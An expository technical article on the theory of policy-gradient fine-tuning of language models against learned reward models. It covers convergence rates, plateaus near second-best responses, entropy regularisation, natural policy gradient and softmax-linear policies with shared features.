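# How fast and in what direction policy gradient improves language models trained against a reward model

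## Fine-tuning a language model against a learned reward

Given a prompt, a large language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and appends it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict text from the web, then train it further to make it useful. In one common form of this later training, a second model scores the responses, and a method called policy gradient adjusts the first model to raise its average score. Mostly since 2019, researchers have worked out parts of the mathematics of how long improvement takes, which responses become more likely, and whether the quality developers want rises with the score.

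The setting comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. Developers fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. They collected human comparisons of responses to roughly 100,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Then they had the language model answer about 100,000 more prompts and updated it to score higher under the reward model. Developers now train leading models over many more rounds, often with an automatic checker in place of the reward model for mathematics and code, but they still generate responses, score them and update the model in the same loop.

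Theorists call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A response is the whole token sequence that the policy generates for one prompt. The base model is the policy at the start of policy-gradient training.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of a reward model is pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise choice, supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that

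$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the scores, developers usually take a language model, attach a small linear layer that outputs a single number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

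A score of this kind is an outcome reward, which arrives once, for the complete response. A process reward arrives during generation, for each partial response, for example after every step of a mathematical argument.

### The objective and its gradient

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with trainable parameters $\theta$. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the usual objective as

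$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is the KL divergence weighted by a coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the base model, and grows as the two become less alike. Developers add the penalty so that the model keeps what it learned earlier.

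A language model builds its distribution over responses one token at a time:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x, y_{<l})\big)_{y_l}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the neural network, which turns the prompt and the tokens so far, $y_{<l}$, into one score per vocabulary item. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

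To raise expected reward one needs its derivative with respect to $\theta$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ sits inside the distribution being averaged over, while the reward function does not depend on it at all. The log-derivative step gets around this. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, it follows that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and so

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

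This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it, and the logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. With the KL penalty, $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y) - \lambda \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ and nothing else in the formula changes. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the response, because probabilities sum to 1 and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ therefore averages to zero. For the same reason, the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined does not affect the average.

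The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, follows a sampled estimate of this gradient. Its three most widely used descendants differ mainly in the baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several responses to one prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean of the others. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets weight 1 and the rest get $-1/3$ each. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. PPO's (proximal policy optimisation) baseline comes from an extra network trained to predict, at each token, the reward still to come. PPO and GRPO also take several steps on one batch. To keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch, they stop rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was drawn. Lambert adds that the KL penalty has become less common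 with the turn to reasoning models, and that many such training runs set $\lambda = 0$.

Most of the theory ignores sampling and assumes exact gradients, which average over every possible response. Nobody can compute that average for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The theory is still useful for understanding slow training, since sampling noise can't be the cause of a slowdown that occurs with exact gradients. It is weaker evidence that training will be fast, because a fast rate may not hold when gradients are estimated from samples.

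A further idealisation is gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters obey

$$\frac{d\theta(t)}{dt} = \nabla \phi(\theta(t)).$$

Razin and colleagues justify using gradient flow by the small learning rates that developers use in RLHF. The objective never decreases along the flow, because its rate of change is the squared length of the gradient.

### Four kinds of policy

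To prove anything, one needs a description of $\pi_\theta$ simple enough to calculate with.

The simplest is the tabular policy, which has a separate trainable number $\theta_{y,x}$ for every response to every prompt and applies one softmax over all responses. For a single prompt its gradient is short enough to read at a glance. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write it as

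$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big).$$

A response's number goes up if its reward is above the current average, by an amount proportional to how often the policy generates it. The tabular policy does not generalise. Training on one prompt has no effect on any other, and the policy treats two responses that differ only by a comma as unrelated.

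A softmax-linear policy gives each complete response the score $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features. An update that raises one response's score therefore tends to raise the scores of responses with similar features, including responses to other prompts. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this policy to model fine-tuning on top of frozen pretrained features. The tabular policy is the special case in which every response has its own feature. The softmax-linear policy does not model token-by-token generation, because it applies a single softmax over whole responses.

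Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, restore that piece with an autoregressive linear policy. It draws each token from a softmax whose scores are linear in fixed features of the prompt and the tokens so far. The policy resembles a transformer, the network design behind current language models, with every layer frozen except the last. It still leaves out feature learning, meaning any change in how the inner layers represent the text.

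In a general autoregressive policy, $f_\theta$ can be any differentiable function, so the class includes a transformer with all its layers in training. But a theorem that holds for every differentiable function cannot use anything specific to transformers or to what they learned in pretraining, which limits what one can prove. Razin and colleagues show that training can be slow for this general class, but they show that it is fast under some reward model only for tabular policies.

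The policy class may not contain the best policy. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call tabular classes complete because they can represent any stochastic policy, though a softmax only approaches a policy that always gives the best response, as that response's score goes to infinity. A class with shared features may contain no good policy, and then training can at most find the best policy in the class. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is linear in the features.

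### Why expected reward is hard to climb

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy is tabular. Expected reward is then $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the good response's score minus the bad one's. This curve is S-shaped, almost flat where the model hardly ever gives the good response, steep in the middle, and almost flat again near the top. It is not concave, because a concave function never falls below the straight line joining two points of its graph. Expected reward is 0.0003 at $s=-8$ and 0.5 at $s=0$, so the line between those points passes through 0.25 at the midpoint $s=-4$, where the curve has only reached 0.018.

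Mei and colleagues prove non-concavity with three responses whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1:

| Scores | Probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.6667 |
| ln 9, ln 16, ln 25 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.50 | 0.5180 |
| ln 3, ln 4, ln 5 (halfway) | 0.25, 0.333, 0.417 | 0.5917 |

The average of the first two rewards is 0.5923, which is less than a thousandth above the value halfway between them, but any margin is enough.

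On a concave function, any point with zero gradient is a global maximum, and textbook results give the rate at which gradient ascent approaches it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these results do not apply to expected reward, which is not concave. Before their work, the general guarantee was only that policy gradient approaches some point where the gradient is zero. That guarantee is weak because the gradient can be close to zero even when the policy is poor. On the S-curve at $s=-8$, for example, the slope is about 0.0003 although the policy earns almost no reward.

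The policy-gradient slope is small at $s=-8$ because of the objective, not the softmax. If someone supplied the good response and trained the model to imitate it, the objective would be $\log\sigma(s)$, which is concave and has a slope of 0.9997 at that point, about 3,000 times the policy-gradient slope. The two slopes differ only by the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ in the tabular formula, which is there because policy gradient learns from a response only as often as the policy produces it. The same contrast holds with shared features. Huang and colleagues note that for softmax-linear policies the pretraining loss is convex, and so easy to minimise, while expected reward is non-concave.

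### What a speed result can state

An upper bound on training time guarantees that the policy will be within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward by time $T$. A lower bound rules out getting there before $T$. Mei and colleagues give one bound of each kind for tabular policies with exact gradients. If the policy starts with equal probabilities on $K$ responses, its expected reward after $t$ steps falls short of the best by at most $5K^2/t$. For large enough $t$, the shortfall is also at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best reward and the second best. For the three responses in the table, these bounds are $45/t$ and about $0.0017/t$. The shortfall therefore shrinks like $1/t$, but the two constants differ by a factor of 27,000, so the bounds leave much uncertainty about whether training takes a hundred steps or a million. Papers usually omit such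 constants and write $O(1/t)$ for the upper bound and $\Omega(1/t)$ for the lower.

A year earlier, Agarwal and colleagues had proved the weaker result that training converges eventually for the tabular softmax policy, without bounding how long it takes.

Lower bounds also vary in scope. The one just given holds for every reward function but only one update rule. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu bound what any algorithm can do, but in the worst case over problems. Many lower bounds rest on a single constructed problem, which is enough to show that no guarantee can cover all problems but is no evidence of how often real training runs resemble it.

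Results also differ in the units they use for speed. Flow time is the $t$ of the differential equation, and with a small learning rate $\alpha$ it corresponds to roughly $t/\alpha$ gradient steps. It depends on the scale of the reward, since without a KL penalty, doubling every reward halves the flow time. A bound in flow time therefore makes sense only for a fixed range of rewards, which Razin and colleagues set to $[-1,1]$. Gradient steps measure computation, but they leave out sampling, and an exact gradient would require an infeasible amount of it. Huang and colleagues count steps and sampled responses separately, which matters for algorithms that take many steps on one batch. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count reward queries, which are requests for the score of a full or partial response. Outcome rewards require one query per response, while process rewards can require one per token,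 so reducing the number of responses need not reduce the number of queries equally.

### Response coverage

Since policy gradient learns from what the policy generates, many bounds depend on how readily it generates a best response. Huang and colleagues measure this by response coverage. Let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of responses to $x$ with the highest reward. Then

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right].$$

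The fraction is the expected number of attempts until the policy produces a best response to $x$, and $C_\pi$ is its average over prompts. Smaller is better, and $C_\pi = 1$ means the policy always produces a best response. Hard prompts dominate the average. A model that finds a best response half the time on one prompt and once in a thousand tries on another has $C_\pi = (2+1000)/2 = 501$, although its average success rate is about 25%. If each prompt has one best response, a policy that picks all $N$ tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of size $k$ has $C_\pi = k^N$.

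Best-of-$N$ sampling is a natural baseline for training. It draws $N$ responses from the base model, without any training, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Huang and colleagues show that it misses a best response with probability at most $C/N$, where $C$ is the base model's coverage. For the two-prompt model, about 50,000 draws per prompt bring this bound below 1%. Ideally, policy gradient would need a comparable number of samples, but the policy's coverage changes as it learns.

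### Learned reward and true reward

"Best" in that definition means best according to whatever function supplies the reward. Nearly all of this theory is likewise stated in terms of the given reward, and a typical theorem concerns the expected value of an arbitrary bounded reward $r$. A learned reward model is bounded if there are finitely many prompts and responses have a maximum length, because it then has only finitely many possible inputs. The theorems therefore cover training against a reward model as well as training against an answer checker.

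These convergence results do not, by themselves, cover the true reward, which is the score that developers want to raise and that the reward model approximates. If the reward model gives its top score to confident wrong answers, and the base model has excellent coverage of them, a theorem that guarantees quick convergence guarantees it to those wrong answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu avoid this issue by using a reward of 1 for the correct response and 0 for anything else, so the training reward is the true reward. Razin and colleagues update the policy with a learned reward, measure the result with a separate true reward, and ask how long the true reward takes to rise. They find that the time depends on how widely the learned reward varies across the responses that the policy is likely to give.

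## Softmax policies with one parameter per response

Training a tabular policy on one prompt doesn't change how it responds to the others, so it's enough to study a single prompt. With $n$ equally likely prompts, each prompt's scores change $1/n$ as fast as they would if it were the only prompt, so all the times below are $n$ times as long.

### How each score moves

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$, $\theta_y$ for its score, and $\bar r = \sum_y \pi(y) r(y)$ for the expected reward. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly increases $\pi(y)$ and takes probability from the other responses in proportion to what each of them has:

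$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y')\big(\mathbb{1}[y'=y] - \pi(y)\big).$$

Multiply by $r(y')$ and sum over $y'$. The first term gives $\pi(y) r(y)$ and the second gives $-\pi(y)\bar r$. Together they are the tabular gradient given earlier, so under gradient flow with no KL penalty

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

The bracketed term is the response's advantage. The best response has a positive advantage until the policy is optimal, so its score never falls. Its probability can still fall if other responses' scores rise faster.

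### Two responses

Take again two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the probability of the better one, so that $\bar r = p$. The better response's score rises at rate $p(1-p)$ and the other's falls at the same rate, so the difference $s$ between them grows at $2p(1-p)$. Since $p=\sigma(s)$ has slope $p(1-p)$ in $s$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The two factors of $p$ have different origins. One is there because the policy seldom gives the better response, so the scores move slowly. The other comes from the softmax, which turns a given change in score into only a small change in probability when the probability is small to begin with. Integrating gives the time to climb from $p_0$ to one half:

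$$T = \frac{1}{2p_0} - \frac{1}{2(1-p_0)} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

| Change in $p$ | Time units |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% to 50% | about 500,000 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 506 |
| 1% to 50% | 54 |
| 10% to 90% | 13 |
| 50% to 99% | 54 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 452 |

When $p$ starts low, the first term dominates, so a policy that is one-tenth as likely to give the better response takes about ten times as long to learn it. The equation is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so learning is as slow near the end as at the beginning. Late in training, the shortfall $1-p$ is about $1/(2t)$. If the two rewards differ by $\Delta$ instead of 1, every time is divided by $\Delta$.

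### Convergence and its rate

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with more responses, training converges to the best one if the gradients are exact and the step size is small enough. Their theorem also covers problems with many steps, provided that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

For one prompt, a fairly short proof by contradiction shows that expected reward approaches the reward of the best response. Expected reward never falls, so it approaches some limit $L$. Suppose the best response has a reward above $L$. The gradient tends to zero, so every response whose reward differs from $L$ must lose all its probability. But the best response's score never falls, so its probability can vanish only if some other score grows without bound. The scores' rates of change add up to zero, so the sum of the scores is constant, and if one score grows without bound,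 another must fall without bound. Only responses with rewards below $L$ can have scores that do this, and a short calculation shows that if one of them does, they all do. The responses with rewards above $L$ then outweigh those with rewards below $L$, so expected reward rises above $L$, which contradicts $L$ being its limit.

This argument gives no time. To get one, Mei and colleagues had to rule out a tiny gradient at a poor policy, at least while the best response $y^\star$ keeps some probability. They used an inequality of the Łojasiewicz type, meaning one that bounds the distance from the maximum by the size of the gradient:

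$$\|\nabla \bar r\| \;\ge\; \pi(y^\star)\,\big(r(y^\star) - \bar r\big).$$

The proof takes one line when the best response is unique. A vector is at least as long as any of its components, and the right-hand side is the component for $y^\star$. Now let $\delta$ be the shortfall $r(y^\star)-\bar r$ and $c$ the smallest probability that $y^\star$ has at any time during training. Along the flow $\delta$ falls at rate $\|\nabla\bar r\|^2$, so

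$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \le -c^2\delta^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta(t) \le \frac{1}{c^2\,t}.$$

The bound becomes $5/(c^2t)$ for discrete steps of size 2/5. The constant $c$ is positive because the best response's probability approaches 1, by the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues. From a uniform start over $K$ responses, that probability only rises, so $c = 1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. A uniform start no longer gives this guarantee with sampled gradients, and the result in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) requires a learning rate that is small relative to the gaps between rewards.

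The factor $\pi(y^\star)$ can't be removed, as an example from Mei and colleagues shows. Three responses have rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities $2\epsilon$, $\tfrac12-2\epsilon$ and $\tfrac12$. The shortfall is nearly 1, but the gradient has norm at most $3\epsilon$. The resulting bound on time can be very loose, because it applies the worst value of $c$ to the whole run and squares it. With two responses and the best one starting at 1% probability, the bound guarantees that the shortfall will fall to one half by time 20,000, but it actually does so by time 54. For language models the uniform-start bound is useless in practice, because $K$ can be around $10^{470}$.

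Mei and colleagues derive the matching lower bound from a reversed inequality, $\|\nabla\bar r\| \le (\sqrt2/\Delta)\,\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. Along the flow, the shortfall is therefore at least about $\Delta^2/(2t)$ late in training, and the two-response example attains this bound. I think the slow ending matters little, because few people care whether a policy gives the best response 99% or 99.9% of the time. The important quantity for fine-tuning is $c$, which can end up far below its starting value.

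### Long stays near a second-best response

The three responses with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1 show how $c$ can shrink. Mei and colleagues ran exact policy gradient on them from two similar starts. The policy was close to optimal after 100 steps when it started from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%. When it started from 1%, 5% and 94%, it first came to favor the second response and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. At the second start the average reward is 0.149, so the best response's score rises at $0.01\times0.851 = 0.0085$ and the second's at $0.05\times0.751=0.0376$. The slightly worse response's score rises more than four times as fast because the policy produces that response five times as often.

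The worst response keeps the policy on the second response for longer. Once the second response has nearly all the probability, its score rises at about the rate of its advantage, which is roughly $0.8\,\pi(3) - 0.1\,\pi(1)$, while the best response's score rises at about $0.1\,\pi(1)$. The best response therefore gains on the second only when $\pi(1) > 4\pi(3)$. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Responses worse than the dominant one bring the average reward below the dominant response's own reward, which gives the dominant response a positive advantage and increases its lead. Once the worst response has faded, the best response still has to overtake the second with a reward gap of 0.1, which takes about $5/\pi(1)$ time units.

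Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) turned this into a lower bound in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For any step size up to 1, there is a starting policy from which the shortfall stays at or above $0.9\Delta$ for at least $C/(\Delta\,\pi_0(y^\star))$ steps, where $C$ is a positive constant and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This bound depends on the starting probability of the best response in the same way as the two-response formula. They also ran 20 trials with six responses, random rewards and random starts. After 30,000 exact gradient steps, some runs still gave the best response less than 99% of the time, and these took orders of magnitude longer than the others to reach 99%. Huang and colleagues prove that even a base model that often gives the best response can enter such a plateau.

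*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* attributes the slow start to the softmax and replaces it with probabilities proportional to $|\theta_y|^q$. The factor $\pi(y)$ in the gradient then becomes $\pi(y)^{1-1/q}$, which is larger than $\pi(y)$ for rare responses and equals 1 at $q=1$. But imitation avoids the slow start while keeping the softmax, so changing either the softmax or the objective helps.

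### When each token is an action

For a policy that writes token by token, reinforcement learning treats the prompt and the tokens so far as a state, and the next token as an action. Give the policy a separate score for every token in every state. With a reward only at the end, the gradient for token $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Pr(\text{policy reaches } s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the expected reward after choosing $a$ minus the expected reward from $s$. The one-step formula had no counterpart to the first factor. The advantage has also changed its meaning, because it now depends on how well the current policy would finish the response.

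To see the effect of the first factor, suppose a response earns 1 if all $N$ of its tokens are right and 0 otherwise, with two options per token and the same probability $p$ of the right one at each position. The product above is then $p^N(1-p)$ at every position, and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^{N+1}(1-p)^2,$$

which is the two-response equation when $N=1$. Starting from $p=\tfrac12$, the policy needs about 290 time units to get the whole response right half the time if $N=10$, and about 118,000 if $N=20$. Agarwal and colleagues prove something similar for a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the end. If the policy takes the useful action with probability below 1/4 in each state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, or about $10^{-12}$ for $H=100$. Their parameters in that result are the probabilities themselves, so the softmax has no part in it.

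One might hope to fix this by starting training from every state equally often, so that no state is hard to reach. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that this isn't enough. They assume exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and at most three actions per state. Rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which they count, called the effective horizon. For a suitable problem with $|\mathcal S|$ states, policy gradient with step size $\eta$ needs at least

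$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Lengthening the effective horizon by a fixed amount doubles the exponent.

The problem is a chain. At its far end, the right action pays nearly 1 and the wrong one nearly −1, so an untrained policy earns about 0 there. Each state $s$ further up offers three actions:

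- *Stop* pays about one half.
- *Continue* pays nothing now and leads towards state $s-1$.
- *Gamble* pays slightly less than stopping and, with a small probability, leads towards state $s-2$.

Always continuing is optimal and worth nearly 1. But continuing is only worthwhile once the policy has learned what to do further down, and until then its score in state $s$ keeps falling. Suppose the policy takes $t$ steps to learn state $s-2$. Gambling then becomes slightly better than stopping and takes over, while continuing is still worse. By the time continuing looks best, its score and that of stopping are both around $-\tfrac12\log t$, ignoring constants. The three scores add up to zero, so gambling's score is about $+\log t$, and the probability of continuing is about $t^{-3/2}$. Recovery takes time inversely proportional to that probability, by the two-response formula, so it takes about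 $t^{3/2}$ steps.

Every second link of the chain raises the learning time to the power 1.5. If state 1 takes a million steps, state 3 takes about $10^9$, state 5 about $10^{13.5}$ and state 7 about $10^{20}$, ignoring constants. The learning time at the first link grows with the number of states, because Li and colleagues put many copies of the end states there, and training visits each copy rarely. A uniform start keeps $c$ at $1/K$ in the one-step problem, but here $c$ falls far below that even with a uniform start.

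It's hard to say how much of this applies to language models. The constants are tiny (the key lemma has a factor of $10^{-10}$), so the theorem describes how training time grows with the horizon but doesn't predict the length of any particular run. The construction also relies on random jumps and on different routes to the same state, whereas appending a token is deterministic and different token sequences never become the same state. But the underlying difficulty seems more general. Suppose a first step leads to high reward only when a competent continuation follows. While the policy can't yet continue competently, that step will have low expected reward, and policy gradient will make it rarer.

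### Entropy regularisation

A common remedy is to add $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, to the objective. Up to a constant, this is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Each reward becomes $r(y)-\tau\log\pi(y)$, which gives rare responses a bonus. In their paper on convergence rates, Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall on this new objective shrinks exponentially instead of like $1/t$. Agarwal and colleagues had proved a polynomial rate for a harsher penalty, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, but had left open whether entropy gives even a polynomial rate.

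The new objective has a different optimum, $\pi(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\tau}$. With two responses the bias is mild, and the better one ends up with probability 99.995% for $\tau=0.1$ and 88% for $\tau=0.5$. The bias is much worse with many responses. If one response out of $10^{470}$ earns 1 and the others earn 0, $\tau$ must be below about 1/1,082 for the optimal policy to give the good one even half the time. More responses also slow the exponential convergence, because the exponent is proportional to the smallest probability of any response during training, which is at most $1/K$.

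Entropy also helps less at the start of training than at the end. In the two-response example, the score difference now grows at rate $2p(1-p)(1-\tau s)$. With $\tau=0.1$, $p$ takes about 320 time units to rise from 0.1% to 50%, instead of 506. Growth is still slow when $p$ is small because the rate still contains the factor $p$.

The gated update of Mei and Osband has a similar limit. In its simplest form it drops every response with a negative advantage from the gradient, so bad responses can no longer strengthen a mediocre one. They prove that the time to escape is at most

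$$\frac{4K}{\Delta_j\,\varepsilon_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(y^\star)},$$

where $j$ is the dominant response, $\Delta_j$ is the reward gap between it and the best one, and $\varepsilon_0 = 1-\pi_0(j)$. The bound covers the time until the best response catches up or the policy leaves the neighbourhood of $j$. They describe it as logarithmic in the starting ratio, which is true of the last factor. But the theorem assumes $\pi_0(y^\star)\ge\varepsilon_0/K$, so $K/\varepsilon_0$ is at least $1/\pi_0(y^\star)$, and the bound grows at least as fast as the ordinary plateau. With two responses the gated flow is $dp/dt = 2p^2(1-p)^3$, which is no faster than before. The gate removes the pull towards the wrong response, and this probably explains its much quicker escape in the three-response example. It doesn't speed up a response that is simply rare. Mei and Osband also give a counterexample with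 shared parameters, in which the gated update can settle on a suboptimal policy.

### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient removes the factor $\pi(y)$ itself. It multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)^\top\big],$$

which measures how strongly the policy's distribution responds to a change in each direction of parameter space. Steps become larger in directions where the distribution barely responds. For a tabular policy with one prompt, $F=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$ and the ordinary gradient is $F$ times the vector of rewards. The two matrices cancel, up to a constant added to every score, and the flow becomes

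$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = r(y)-\bar r, \qquad \pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

In the two-response example, $s$ now grows at a constant rate of 1. Reaching 50% takes 4.6 time units from a starting probability of 1% and 6.9 from 0.1%, compared with 54 and 506 before. The best response also never loses probability along the way, because its logit rises relative to each other response's logit at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards.

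The general bound follows from $\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y^\star) = \delta(t)$. The log-probability can rise by at most $\log(1/\pi_0(y^\star))$ in total, and $\delta$ never increases, so $\delta(t)\le\log(1/\pi_0(y^\star))/t$. This bound depends only logarithmically on the starting probability. Huang and colleagues give the corresponding bound for discrete steps over many prompts as $\log C/(\eta t)$, where $C$ is the base model's response coverage. In multi-step problems the pseudoinverse also cancels the probability of reaching a state. Agarwal and colleagues show that, with a large enough step size, natural policy gradient finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, however many states and actions there are. The chain of Li and colleagues therefore doesn't slow natural policy gradient much.

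For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Fisher matrix $F$ has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store. The natural gradient direction can be found without forming $F$, by using regression to find the vector $w$ for which $w\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ best predicts the advantage $A(s,a)$. But $w$ is as long as the parameter vector, and the regression has to be solved again at every update. Li and colleagues point out that PPO descends from natural policy gradient, though PPO doesn't use $F$.

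The other difficulty is that the exact update uses the advantage of every response, including those the policy almost never gives. A developer has to estimate those advantages from samples, and a response with probability 0.1% takes about a thousand draws to appear. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for error in the regression that estimates the advantages, their guarantee weakens from $1/T$ to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps and gains two error terms. One of these measures the error of the fitted advantages on states that a better policy would visit, and the current policy may have little data from those states.

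## Softmax policies with shared features

A softmax-linear policy usually has far fewer parameters than responses, so training can't change one response's score on its own. Take a single prompt and no KL penalty, and give response $y$ the feature vector $\phi_y$ and the score $\phi_y^\top\theta$. Under gradient flow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,\phi_y, \qquad \frac{d(\phi_z^\top\theta)}{dt}=\sum_y (\phi_z^\top\phi_y)\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r).$$

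Each term in the second sum is the tabular rate for $y$ times the overlap $\phi_z^\top\phi_y$. In a tabular policy, a response has overlap 1 with itself and 0 with every other response. With shared features, reinforcing $y$ also raises the score of every response that overlaps positively with $y$ and lowers the score of every response that overlaps negatively.

### Three responses and one feature

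Suppose the best, middle and worst responses have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a single feature value $x_y$. There is then one parameter, and its rate of change is the covariance between feature and reward, which is a sum over pairs of responses:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(x,r)=\sum_{\{y,z\}}\pi(y)\,\pi(z)\,(x_y-x_z)\,(r(y)-r(z)).$$

With feature values 3, 1 and 0, this equals $\pi_b\pi_m+3\pi_b\pi_w+0.5\,\pi_m\pi_w$, where the subscripts stand for best, middle and worst. Every term is positive, so $\theta$ rises without limit. The best response has the largest feature value, so its probability approaches 1. Late in training, the shortfall in expected reward is about $1/(4t)$. It shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, as it does for a tabular policy.

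Sharing a feature can greatly speed up early learning. At $\theta=-3$, the best, middle and worst responses have probabilities 0.012%, 4.7% and 95.2%, and the best response reaches 50% after about 43 time units. A tabular policy with the same starting probabilities needs roughly a million time units, because it first moves to the middle response and stalls there. With the shared feature, shifting probability from the worst response to the middle one raises $\theta$, which also raises the probability of the best response.

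Other feature values give very different results:

| Feature values (best, middle, worst) | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | On the best response |
| 1, 3, 0 | On a mixture of 21%, 68% and 11%, with expected reward 0.55 |
| 2, 0, 1 | On the best response if its probability starts above 8.9%, on the middle one if it starts below |

If the best, second-best and worst responses have feature values 1, 3 and 0, no value of $\theta$ gives the best response more than 35% of the probability. A large positive $\theta$ favours the second-best response, and a large negative $\theta$ favours the worst. The same problem arises with many features whenever the best response's feature vector is a weighted average of the others', because its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them.

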